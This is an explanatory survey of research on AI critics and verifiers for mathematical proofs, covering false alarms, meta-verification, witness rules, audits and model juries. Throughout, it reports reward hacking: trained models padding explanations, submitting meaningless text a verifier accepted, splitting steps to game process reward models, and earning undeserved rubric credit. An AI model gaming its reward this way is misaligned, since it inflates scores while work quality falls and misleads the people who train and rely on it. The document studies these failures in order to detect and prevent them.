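The problem defined congruence as having the same remainder on division and stated that congruences can be added and subtracted. The solution used the fact that 10 is congruent to −1 modulo 11 to conclude that 10ᵏ is congruent to (−1)ᵏ. Replacing each power of 10 in the number with the matching power of −1 gives the alternating sum of the digits.

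The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted the logic but called the proof incomplete because it multiplied congruences and raised them to powers, and the problem hadn't listed rules for either operation. Both rules are standard and follow easily from the listed ones, since multiplying by a whole number is repeated addition or subtraction. The problem didn't restrict solvers to the listed rules, and the judge's prompt allowed it to accept obvious claims.

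The prompt also listed eleven categories of error, and a proof failed if the judge marked any of them. This made false alarms more likely, because they can add up across categories as well as across steps.

Even so, the judge's verdicts on 240 proofs had a correlation of 0.88 with human ones.

The pass rate depended heavily on the judge. Averaged over ten models that each tried 200 problems, Gemini passed 29% of the proofs, DeepSeek-R1 42% and Doubao 1.6 51%. Gemini agreed closely with people, which suggests that the other two mostly missed errors and that the true share of correct proofs was only somewhat above 29%.

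Another experiment supports this. The researchers told three of the solvers to argue rigorously and to prove any non-trivial theorem they used. If Gemini had been rejecting many sound proofs for using unproved theorems, their pass rates should have risen. One rose from 24.5% to 28.0%, but the other two fell, from 21.0% to 20.5% and from 37.0% to 32.5%. The solvers may not have followed the instruction well, so this is only weak evidence.

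### Checking the critic's objections

A critic can also be right that a proof is flawed but invent the flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, address this with meta-verification, in which a second model checks the first one's objections. The training works as follows:

1. Experts give each proof a score s of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.
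2. A verifier learns to write an analysis of the proof and predict its score. If it predicts s′ and uses the required format, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. This reward doesn't depend on the analysis, so a verifier can earn full marks for a right score with invented reasons.
3. Experts score some of the verifier's analyses. An analysis gets 0 if every defect it names is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all genuine, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly expressed or its score doesn't fit the defects.
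4. A second model, the meta-verifier, learns to predict these scores.
5. The verifier then trains further, with its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.

Suppose an expert scores a proof 0.5, and the verifier also scores it 0.5 but names one real defect and one invented one. Without meta-verification, the verifier's reward is 1. With meta-verification, it is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, or 0 if both defects are invented.

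On proofs kept out of training, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so some of the gain could come from analyses that score higher without being better.

The result also provides little evidence about false alarms on valid proofs. The original rule already gives a verifier no reward for scoring a valid proof 0, so meta-verification mainly discourages inventing defects in flawed proofs.

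Meta-verification doesn't directly discourage missed errors either. The meta-verifier's instructions limit it to the defects listed in the analysis. If the analysis lists none, the meta-verifier must treat that as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious errors. Only the score for the proof penalises the miss.

Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and an objection counted only if most meta-verification checks confirmed it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no objection was confirmed, it got a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figures.

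For the hardest problems, the system kept improving proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the search reached its limit. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64. If each check independently had a 2% chance of rejecting a sound proof, only 27% of sound proofs would pass them all. The false alarm rate may have been lower for these proofs, but the search also favoured proofs that this verifier tended to pass.

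### Requiring a witness

Another way to control false alarms is to make the critic support each objection with something that others can check. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this a witness, which could be a counterexample, a violated condition or an algebra mistake in a particular line. The judge then has to understand only the short passage that the witness concerns, not the whole solution.

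n = 2 is a counterexample to the earlier claim that 7 never divides n² + n + 1. A critic that calls 10ᵏ ≡ (−1)ᵏ (mod 11) false can't give a counterexample, because the congruence holds for every integer k ≥ 0.

Marro and colleagues had eight models write questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. A panel of other models judged each critique, and people decided the cases when the panel wasn't unanimous. Under the rules, a critique failed if it raised only minor points or named the wrong problem, even if the answer had some other error. A critique with several claims succeeded if at least one identified a real, substantive error, although it could be rejected for making too many claims.

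The critics challenged 618 answers. The panel unanimously upheld 566 of these challenges and rejected 10, which suggests that false alarms were rare. But many of the answers came from weak models and contained real errors. With stronger work, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the challenges. The experiment also didn't test critics without the witness rule, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the rule prevented.

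Some errors have no short witness, and Marro and colleagues mention existence claims as one example. Suppose a solution falsely claims that a³ + b³ = c³ for some positive whole numbers. No single example can refute this, because the critic has to show that every choice of a, b and c fails. Here the critic can cite a known theorem, but a new claim might have no such theorem.

A true claim with a missing proof has no counterexample either, so the protocol also allows "obscurity" claims, in which the critic identifies a missing or unexplained step that prevents anyone from checking the answer with reasonable effort. The missing remainders in the proof that 7 never divides n² + 1 would qualify. But the judge must then decide whether the gap is serious, which raises the same problem as the divisibility proof for 11. A critic could present its complaint about the unlisted rules as an obscurity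 claim.

A witness requirement therefore works best against claims that something is false. It is less effective against excessive demands for justification, and it doesn't settle disputes about conventions. The zero on the diagonal in Sun's example is a valid witness under the general definition.

Surviving criticism doesn't prove that an answer is right, either. Marro and colleagues took answers that nobody had successfully challenged and had GPT-5.4 compare pairs that addressed the same question. It judged 4.2% of the pairs incompatible, which means at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong.

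### When to prefer which mistake

A stricter critic tends to catch more gaps and reject more sound work. In Sun's comparison, the strict prompt caught 0.33 more invalid proofs than the ordinary one but passed one fewer valid proof. The prompts differed in other ways too, so strictness may not explain the whole difference.

How strict a critic should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a missed error, A the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that the solution is flawed. Accepting the solution has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A. The critic should therefore flag it when

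p > A/(A + M).

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the critic should flag any step with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

More false alarms are worth accepting in the final check before other people rely on a proof, because one missed error can invalidate everything built on the proof. They are also worth accepting when choosing among many attempts at an easy problem, since another sound attempt will probably remain if the critic rejects one. A very hard problem may have only one sound attempt, and rejecting it would lose the solution, so a person should look at promising attempts that the critic flags.

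A critic that helps a human reviewer needs a low false alarm rate. Suppose 10 of 100 solutions are flawed, and the critic catches 9 of them but also flags 45% of the sound ones. The reviewer gets about 50 flagged solutions, of which only 9 contain an error. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the flags, including the correct ones.

False alarms are also harmful in teaching, because a student may conclude that a valid method is wrong. If a critic can't follow a step and can't show that it fails, it should ask the student to justify the step before taking off marks.

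## What happens when a model is trained or selected to satisfy a critic

A false alarm prompts someone to look again, but an error the critic misses goes unnoticed and affects whatever its verdicts are used to decide. The simplest use of those verdicts is to select solutions. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, of which 60 are sound, 30 have obvious errors such as 7 × 8 = 54, and 10 have subtle errors. Suppose also that the critic passes 90% of the sound solutions, 5% of those with obvious errors and 60% of those with subtle errors.

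| | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 54 |
| Open error | 30 | 1.5 |
| Subtle error | 10 | 6 |
| Flawed share of all solutions | 40% | 12% |
| Subtle share of flawed solutions | 25% | 80% |

Selection is worthwhile here because it cuts the share of flawed solutions from 40% to 12%. But nearly all the improvement comes from removing solutions with obvious errors. Solutions with subtle errors fall only from 10% of the original set to 9.8% of the accepted set.

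On a hard problem, most of the solutions the same critic accepts can be flawed. If only 5 of the 100 solutions are sound, 65 have open errors and 30 have subtle ones, it accepts 4.5 sound solutions, 3.25 with open errors and 18 with subtle errors. About 70% of the accepted solutions then have a subtle error, although the critic's pass rate for each type hasn't changed.

### From selection to training

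Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the model. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a verifier scores them, and an update makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The verifier can be a PRM, a prompted critic or a program that compares answers. Over many rounds, this changes how often the model makes each kind of error. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model's score rises while the quality of its work falls.

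Training doesn't have to make the mix of accepted solutions worse. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from an ideal case in which training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the initial probability of solution y, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

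The probabilities of two solutions with the same reward grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. In the first example, the ratio of accepted sound solutions to accepted subtly flawed ones would stay at 9 to 1 however long training lasted.

Real training differs from this, partly because an update for one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others. Li and colleagues studied the effect in a model small enough for them to compute the probability of every possible answer. The task was 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each one, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong.

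When each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%, because the same answer was penalised on the other 63 problems. When the same wrong answer was acceptable on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average. That average is uncertain, since the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting level. With triple the learning rate, the share rose in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points.

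If the same holds for step-level critics, errors that a critic consistently misses may become more common during training, while those it misses only occasionally may become rarer. A critic that accepts "clearly" in place of a proof on every problem would then be more dangerous than one that makes the same number of unrelated mistakes. This extrapolates from two-digit answers to long arguments, but it is a reason to care about which errors a critic consistently misses as well as how many it misses overall.

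### Verifiers that accept too much

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can score a model's reasons exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action by a software agent, depending on ten features such as the tool in use and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out which features justify each decision. The model must explain a decision by citing features. Its true score combines the precision and recall of those citations, with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision.

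The researchers corrupted this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. The table gives its true score afterwards, on rule sets it had not trained on. Where an entry has two figures, they come from two separate runs.

| What the verifier rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|
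| Exact reasons | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact reasons under rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Reasons as a language model read them | 0.865 |
| Reasons, with related features confused | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Reasons, with 5% random noise | 0.821 |
| Reasons, with 15% random noise | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Reasons, with 30% random noise | 0.641 |
| The right decision only | 0.714 |
| Citing the necessary features, with no penalty for others | 0.692 |
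| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last two verifiers tend to be too lenient because they do not penalize irrelevant citations. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. In the first run with the last verifier, its score on the new rule sets reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667.

Rewarding only the decision failed differently. Almost every attempt reached the right decision, so the attempts in a group all got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

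Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models exploited verifiers that erred towards acceptance. Verifiers that erred towards rejection could do similar damage. Random noise made the verifier too harsh, and at 15% and 30% noise the model ended well below its starting score, about as low as with the exploited verifiers. The paper's conclusion that harsh verifiers only diluted the learning signal is therefore too mild. Unlike with the exploited verifiers, though, nobody would have mistaken the result for success, because under heavy noise the verifier's own score was lower than the true score.

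The comparison is fairer if it allows for how badly each verifier ranks explanations. Let s be the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u the share of training steps on which rewards differ within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues measured damage as the true score lost relative to exact rewards, and fitted

damage ≈ β · s · u,

with β = 1.81 for verifiers that accept too much and 0.77 for those that reject too much. If s is 0.2 and u is 0.5, the predicted losses are 0.18 and 0.08. The ratio between the two values of β is 2.3, with an interval from 1.7 to 7.3.

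In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but its interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the verifier that rewarded citing enough features also varied, from 0.218 in the original runs to between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later ones, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. Several of the original results come from single runs, and no model was larger than 4 billion parameters. Citing features from a fixed list is also much simpler than writing a proof, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

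### How correctness falls while the score rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for reward hacking under a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the reward improves but correct responses fall from 54% to 49%. In terms of rates of change, correctness falls whenever

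p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

Two effects determine whether q grows. First, missed errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so common ones reinforce themselves. This effect never helps correct responses gain on missed errors. Second, the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones can also make missed errors more or less likely, depending on what missed errors and correct responses have in common. If the second effect works against missed errors strongly enough to outweigh the first, q falls.

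The combined effect of the two forces is easiest to see on a problem with one correct response, one missed error and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. If g is the probability of the correct response and h is the probability of the missed error, log(h/g) changes at the rate (1 − p)(h − g), so whichever is more probable gains on the other. In the selection example, the combined effect would favour the sound solutions on the easier problem, where 54 sound and 6 subtly flawed solutions pass, and the errors on the hard problem, where 4.5 sound and 18 flawed solutions pass.

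Simulations by Moya and colleagues are consistent with this. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start of training, correctness rose throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the beginning.

They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to convert six digits into twelve according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong before them. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained on examples that included copying the hint, so 39.1% of its responses were errors the verifier missed and 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the researchers deliberately introduced both the verifier's weakness and the model's habit of exploiting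 it, the experiment shows how fast missed errors can replace correct responses once they are common, but gives little evidence of how often models discover such errors.

A developer can't rely on the training record to reveal that a verifier has accepted wrong responses. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training takes the same course and leaves the same record of problems, responses, rewards and updates. Any program that checks only this record must therefore flag both cases or neither. The proof assumes no outside knowledge of the task, so someone who knows some mathematics may still find the error by reading an accepted solution.

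### Gaps between the score and the quality

In larger experiments, the gap opens without planted examples. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a critic checked the answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Three stronger models not used in training checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

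Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training critic that all three stronger models rejected.

| Training critic | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker critic, a growing share of what the model learned was how to get undeserved credit. These rates are probably underestimates, because a credit was counted only if every judge agreed it was undeserved. But the judges are language models too, and each configuration had only one training run.

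The stronger critic solved only part of the problem. On the medical questions, judges using the rubrics preferred the answers of the model trained with this critic 85.8% of the time. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and under 9% was for mistakes it should avoid. A list of required cases helps a critic notice omissions in a finished proof, but it could encourage the same padding if developers used it as the only reward.

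*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers that check final answers in mathematics. Rule-based programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of right ones on average, usually because of an unexpected format. Having a small language model recheck the rejected answers raised the trained model's average accuracy on six tests from 55.0% to 57.3%.

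Further training made the small verifier better on a fixed set of answers, raising its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall of correct answers from 0.49 to 0.62, but it also made the verifier a worse reward for training another model. After about 450 rounds, the training score jumped, and GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers later fell steeply, because the model being trained had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted. That model's best accuracy before the collapse was 55.6%.

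Huang and colleagues had no such trouble with xVerify-3B-Ia, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that it resists nonsense, but not that it can judge arguments, and a larger xVerify model did badly on the *PRIME* tests of lucky answers.

Two studies used process reward models (PRMs), critics that score individual steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models raised their rewards by changing how they divided solutions, writing many trivial steps when the reward depended on the fraction of valid ones and a single large step when extra steps diluted the reward. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that when a PRM's combined step scores were the whole reward, those scores rose quickly while the share of correct final answers stayed nearly flat. It instead uses the PRM only on problems where checking the answers gives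 every attempt the same reward. Step scores and the share of correct answers then rose together, but this agreement can't show whether the reasoning was sound.

Training against a critic doesn't always end this way. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model to write proofs, with rewards from GPT-OSS-20B, which graded the proofs using rubrics. The model's scores rose both in training and on two separate proof benchmarks.

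### Whether training concentrates subtle errors

These studies show a growing gap between the critic's score and a better measure of quality, but not which kinds of errors account for it. None of them shows a model's mistakes shifting towards unjustified steps, missing cases or circular arguments because a critic misses them. In some of the clearest cases, the output that exploited the critic was padding or nonsense that any attentive person would have noticed.

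Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to an answer, because they sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, the critic treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match. The first two causes resemble omissions and gaps in a proof. The shares barely changed during training, even as the number of undeserved credits grew, so the model produced more errors of each kind rather than shifting towards one. However, GPT-5.4 did the sorting, and the criteria applied to whole answers, so the analysis could have missed a shift between kinds of faulty step.

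The evidence is better for the effect of selection alone. In *AdvancedMathBench*, unjustified leaps made up a much larger share of the invalid proofs GPT-5.5 accepted than of the failures in its own proofs, though this comparison was only suggestive.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only final answers encourages models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it, which would make one kind of incomplete solution more common. It leaves a controlled training experiment to future work. To test the wider hypothesis, experts would have to measure a critic's blind spots, then classify the errors in a model's solutions to the same problems before and after training against that critic.

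### Held-out critics

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring a trained model's output twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel of verifiers the model has never encountered. A model that has really improved should do well on both.

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel exposed the gap in this way, and they could also have used it to decide when to stop training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker critic peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training critic's own score would not have helped, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

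They also found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable the model found the same answers without the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof, which rules out a guarantee but not signs that usually work.

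A held-out critic can detect the problem but doesn't fix it. If it shares a weakness with the training critic, it will miss some of the same errors. A panel whose members share a weakness may also agree on a wrong verdict.

### Retraining on what the critic accepted

Another response is to train the critic to reject the flawed solutions it accepts, but someone has to find them first. In the first selection example, a reader would have to check about ten accepted solutions to find each subtle error. Meta-verification doesn't help find these errors, because it checks a critic's objections and an accepted solution may have none.

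*V1* (2026) uses a related method that trains one model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own latest solutions. The critic therefore adapts as the solver changes, whether or not it accepted the earlier solutions. The resulting model solved problems more accurately than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

When both solutions in a pair were wrong, the method let the model earn reward by writing empty or obviously bad solutions that were easy to judge. The developers prevented this by requiring at least one correct solution in each pair, so they needed to know which solutions were correct. The reported improvement is in solving problems, which doesn't show that the critic missed fewer subtle errors.

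### Audits

An audit during training gives the model information that the critic lacks. In Moya and colleagues' digit experiment, a program checked a random sample of the accepted responses against the truth. The researchers used the errors it found to estimate which change to the model would make missed errors more likely, then subtracted that change from the ordinary update.

The same parameters produce all the responses, so this can also suppress correct ones. The researchers tried removing the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If acceptance stays the same and missed errors fall, correct responses must rise by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of correct responses after training, averaged over five runs.

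| Accepted responses audited | Full correction | Correction that preserves acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| 50% | 97.2 | 93.9 |
| All | 98.4 | 97.2 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses worked almost as well as auditing all of them. Preserving acceptance raised correctness sooner but didn't improve the final result.

At the 25% rate, the second method needed about 72 audits per run, which took no human time because a program supplied the answers. At 90 minutes per solution, as in *Hard2Verify*, 72 audits would take people 108 hours, and training a large model would require many more audits. The auditors would also have to notice the subtle errors themselves, because any kind of error they always overlooked would continue to be rewarded.

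Li and colleagues found that two repairs to their verifier that removed equally many wrong acceptances led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. They advise concentrating first on mistakes that the model already makes across many problems. Random audits of a model's own accepted work do this to some extent, because they turn up common mistakes more often than rare ones.

Developers can also audit a critic before training by measuring how often it prefers the worse of two solutions and whether its scores tend to be too high or too low. Arunkumar and colleagues expected their language-model judge to be exploited because its scores were too generous early in training. But the audit showed that it ranked explanations well, and in a single run, the model trained with it did about as well as those trained on exact rewards.

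### Scoring pessimistically

Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers who can't avoid verifier errors to prefer a verifier that rejects too much. The rule-based programs in Huang and colleagues' study support this advice in a mild case. They rejected many right answers, which lowered accuracy by 2.3 points compared with the best combined verifier, but training stayed stable.

When a critic is used for selection, a stricter threshold rejects more flawed solutions but also more sound ones. Suppose that a stricter threshold in the first example passes 70% of the sound solutions, 1% of those with open errors and 30% of those with subtle ones. The critic then accepts 42, 0.3 and 3 solutions of each kind, so the flawed share of accepted solutions falls from 12% to 7%, but 12 more sound solutions are rejected. On a hard problem with only one sound attempt, the same threshold would reject that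 attempt 30% of the time.

If a critic rejects every attempt at a problem during training, all the attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. Harsh scores that rank solutions badly can also make the model worse, as happened in the runs with heavy noise. Strictness helps most with errors that the critic already scores low. If a PRM gives a circular step 0.95 and a sound but unusual one 0.85, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 rejects the sound step and keeps the circular one.

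## Repeated, combined and specially trained critics

Raising a critic's threshold doesn't help with an error that the critic scores as sound. A second reading by the same critic or a different one might catch it, and so might a critic trained on examples of that error. The benefit of extra checking depends mainly on whether the critics miss the same errors.

### The arithmetic of adding critics

Suppose each of four critics misses 50% of subtle errors and flags 10% of sound solutions, and their mistakes are independent. If one objection is enough to reject a solution, an error gets through only when all four critics miss it, which happens 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time. But a sound solution has to satisfy all four critics, so the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

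Now suppose 30% of subtle errors fall in a blind spot that all four critics share. Adding more critics with the same blind spot can't bring the miss rate below 30%. If each critic still misses 50% overall, it must miss 2/7 of the other errors, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. The table gives the results in percent.

| Objections needed to reject | Missed errors, no shared blind spot | Missed errors, 30% blind spot | False alarms |
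|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from a single critic | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 of 4 | 6 | 30 | 34 |
| 2 of 4 | 31 | 35 | 5 |
| 3 of 4 (majority) | 69 | 53 | 0.4 |

Majority voting nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more errors than a single critic. When each critic is more likely to miss an error than to catch it, the majority usually misses it too. Requiring two objections works better here because it reduces both false alarms and missed errors.

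IneqMath's separate judges reject a solution on any one objection, and meta-verification could remove some of the false alarms that such a rule causes.

### A jury of models

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on real critics. Each juror first reads the problem and the numbered steps without seeing the other jurors' views. For each defect it finds, it records the affected steps, the severity and quotations as evidence. The jury then reaches a verdict in one of two ways.

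In consolidation, one model rereads the solution alongside all the jurors' findings, checks each one, and adds any defects the jurors missed. It is instructed not to treat the number of jurors who raised a point as evidence.

In deliberation, the jurors argue over the findings. A moderator chooses who speaks next and which disagreement to address, but it never sees the problem or the solution, which is meant to stop it from acting as an extra juror. The discussion ends when the jurors agree, repeat themselves or go a full round without a new argument. A defect stands if a majority endorsed it or nobody contested it, so a defect that only one juror raised can survive.

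The main test used the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of flawed steps missed, then the percentage of correct steps flagged. The second percentage follows from the study's published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Jury | Best juror alone | Majority vote | Any juror objects | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | 17 / 15 | 37 / 7 | 12 / 24 | 13 / 18 |
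| Five large open models | 45 / 8 | 57 / 4 | 25 / 16 | 25 / 14 |
| Five small or medium open models | 50 / 6 | 62 / 2 | 22 / 20 | 23 / 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b three times | 45 / 7 | 48 / 6 | 26 / 13 | 21 / 14 |

In every jury, majority voting missed more errors than the best juror, as expected from the arithmetic. The any-objection rule caught many more errors but roughly doubled the false alarms in three of the four juries. Deliberation missed about as many errors as the any-objection rule, with fewer false alarms in the mixed juries.

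Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain in accuracy comes from pooling independent readings, while deliberation mainly turns them into a single verdict. Their second test supports this. On DeltaBench, a set of long solutions in science, coding and general reasoning, the any-objection rule scored 61.7 and deliberation 61.5, while GPT-5.4 alone scored 61.8.

A jury adds little to a critic that is already much better than the rest. Adding four models to GPT-5.4 raised its score on Hard2Verify only from 83.9 to 84.4, well within the margin of error. Weaker models gained much more. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b with deliberation scored 82.3 and cost $12.35 for the whole set, while a single reading by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and cost $79.13.

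### How many misses the jurors share

Models from different developers evidently miss many of the same flawed steps. The five jurors in the first row all missed the same 11.6% of flawed steps, compared with the 0.5% expected if their misses were independent. For the large open models, the observed share is 25% and the expected share 6%. For the smaller ones, the shares are 22% and 7%.

A common blind spot is only one possible reason why critics seem to miss the same errors. Some errors are hard for any reader to spot. Hard2Verify also counts later steps that depend on an error as wrong, so overlooking one mistake can add several misses. And if the annotators wrongly marked a sound step as flawed, every critic that correctly accepts it will appear to miss an error.

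gpt-oss-120b missed 26% of the flawed steps in all three readings, compared with the 10% expected if the readings had been independent. Under the simple model above, about 24% of the flawed steps would be in this critic's blind spot, so further readings would catch almost nothing more. Real errors vary more gradually in difficulty than that model assumes, and deliberation reduced the misses to 21%. Once the jurors had one another's objections, they could catch some steps that none of them had flagged alone, perhaps because an objection to one step exposed later steps that relied on it.

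Mixing models gave no clear advantage over repeating one good model. The three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3, while the jury of five smaller models, which included gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.8. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the other four jurors were weaker. A better test would compare juries whose members are equally accurate on their own.

### What the defect taxonomy can show

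Wang and colleagues also used a jury to study mistakes in solutions to the 2026 AIME. A language model sorted the reported defects into 56 types across eight categories. In 1,920 solutions by Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, the jury reported 3,384 defects. The most common type, at 27.4%, was continuing to reason from a false premise. Numerical errors made up 4.7%, incomplete case analysis 3.8%, unproven assumptions 3.6% and circular checks 0.7%.

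These figures don't show which errors juries miss, because the data leave out any error that every juror overlooked. Circular checks may be rare or hard for the jurors to notice. Nobody checked the individual findings against human judgments.

A retry experiment suggests that the jury's findings contain useful information. The solver tried again on the 877 solutions in which the jury had reported a defect. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was.

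### When the critic and the author are the same model

A critic may be especially likely to miss errors in its own model's work, because it would find the same bad argument convincing. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that writes and checks proofs for open research problems. In the earliest version, one model wrote the proofs and checked them in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws. An, Ye and colleagues attribute this to the writer and checker sharing reasoning tendencies.

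That explanation is plausible, but they don't compare the model with an equally strong critic on the same proofs, so the flaws might have been hard for any critic. Using the same model for both jobs also doesn't always fail. In a later result with GPT-5.5 writing and checking, the finished system accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts accepted all 17.

By then the system had changed in other ways. The checker first examines the proof's structure and citations, including whether the proof addresses the original problem, and then checks the reasoning step by step. The sample is also small. Even if 16% of the proofs the checker accepts were usually flawed, 17 accepted proofs would all be sound about 5% of the time. The result also does not show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

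A controlled test would have two models check each other's solutions as well as their own. Let m(A, B) be the share of errors in B's solutions that critic A misses. The average extra share that a model misses in its own work is

[m(A, A) + m(B, B) − m(A, B) − m(B, A)]/2.

Suppose A misses 40% of its own errors and 30% of B's, while B misses 35% of each model's errors. On average, the models miss their own errors more often than each other's by (40 + 35 − 30 − 35)/2 = 5 percentage points. Each model appears once as a critic and once as an author on both sides of the subtraction, so a generally weak critic or an author with unusually subtle errors won't distort the result, provided those effects are additive.

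The cross-checking experiment in *Hard2Verify* came close to this design, but it doesn't clearly support the hypothesis, because Gemini's solutions were the hardest to check for both GPT-5 and Gemini itself.

### Sixteen readings of an olympiad proof

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, from October 2026, tests repeated grading on proofs marked with partial credit. Its Trojan-Bench(H) set has 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers planted errors in correct solutions that should lose a particular number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts then graded each solution from 0 to 7 and agreed on a final grade.

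The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j. Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance if each grader kept the same overall distribution of grades. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the weights are squared, a six-point disagreement counts 36 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

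The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The study uses 0.70, a threshold from educational testing, as the minimum for automated scoring. No model's agreement with the experts' final grades reached 0.70, even when the model was given a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without these, the best model reached 0.53. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026. The study used only 48 solutions, so small differences between models mean little.

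With the marking scheme, the models gave about 1.5 points too many on average. (One appendix describes the average as too strict, but the results tables and worked examples show over-grading.) The scheme seems to lead some models to award points for each part separately, even when a later part depends on an earlier mistake. Without the scheme, Kimi-K2.5 listed the fatal errors in one worthless solution and gave it an average of 0.7 points. With the scheme, it gave the same solution full marks all 16 times.

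Taking the most common of 16 grades improved agreement with the experts by only about 5% over a single grade. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from 0.449 to 0.454, and its 16 grades were identical for 38 of the 48 solutions. It gave full marks every time to one solution that the experts graded 5, and in at least one response it identified an algebraic error but dismissed it as a typo.

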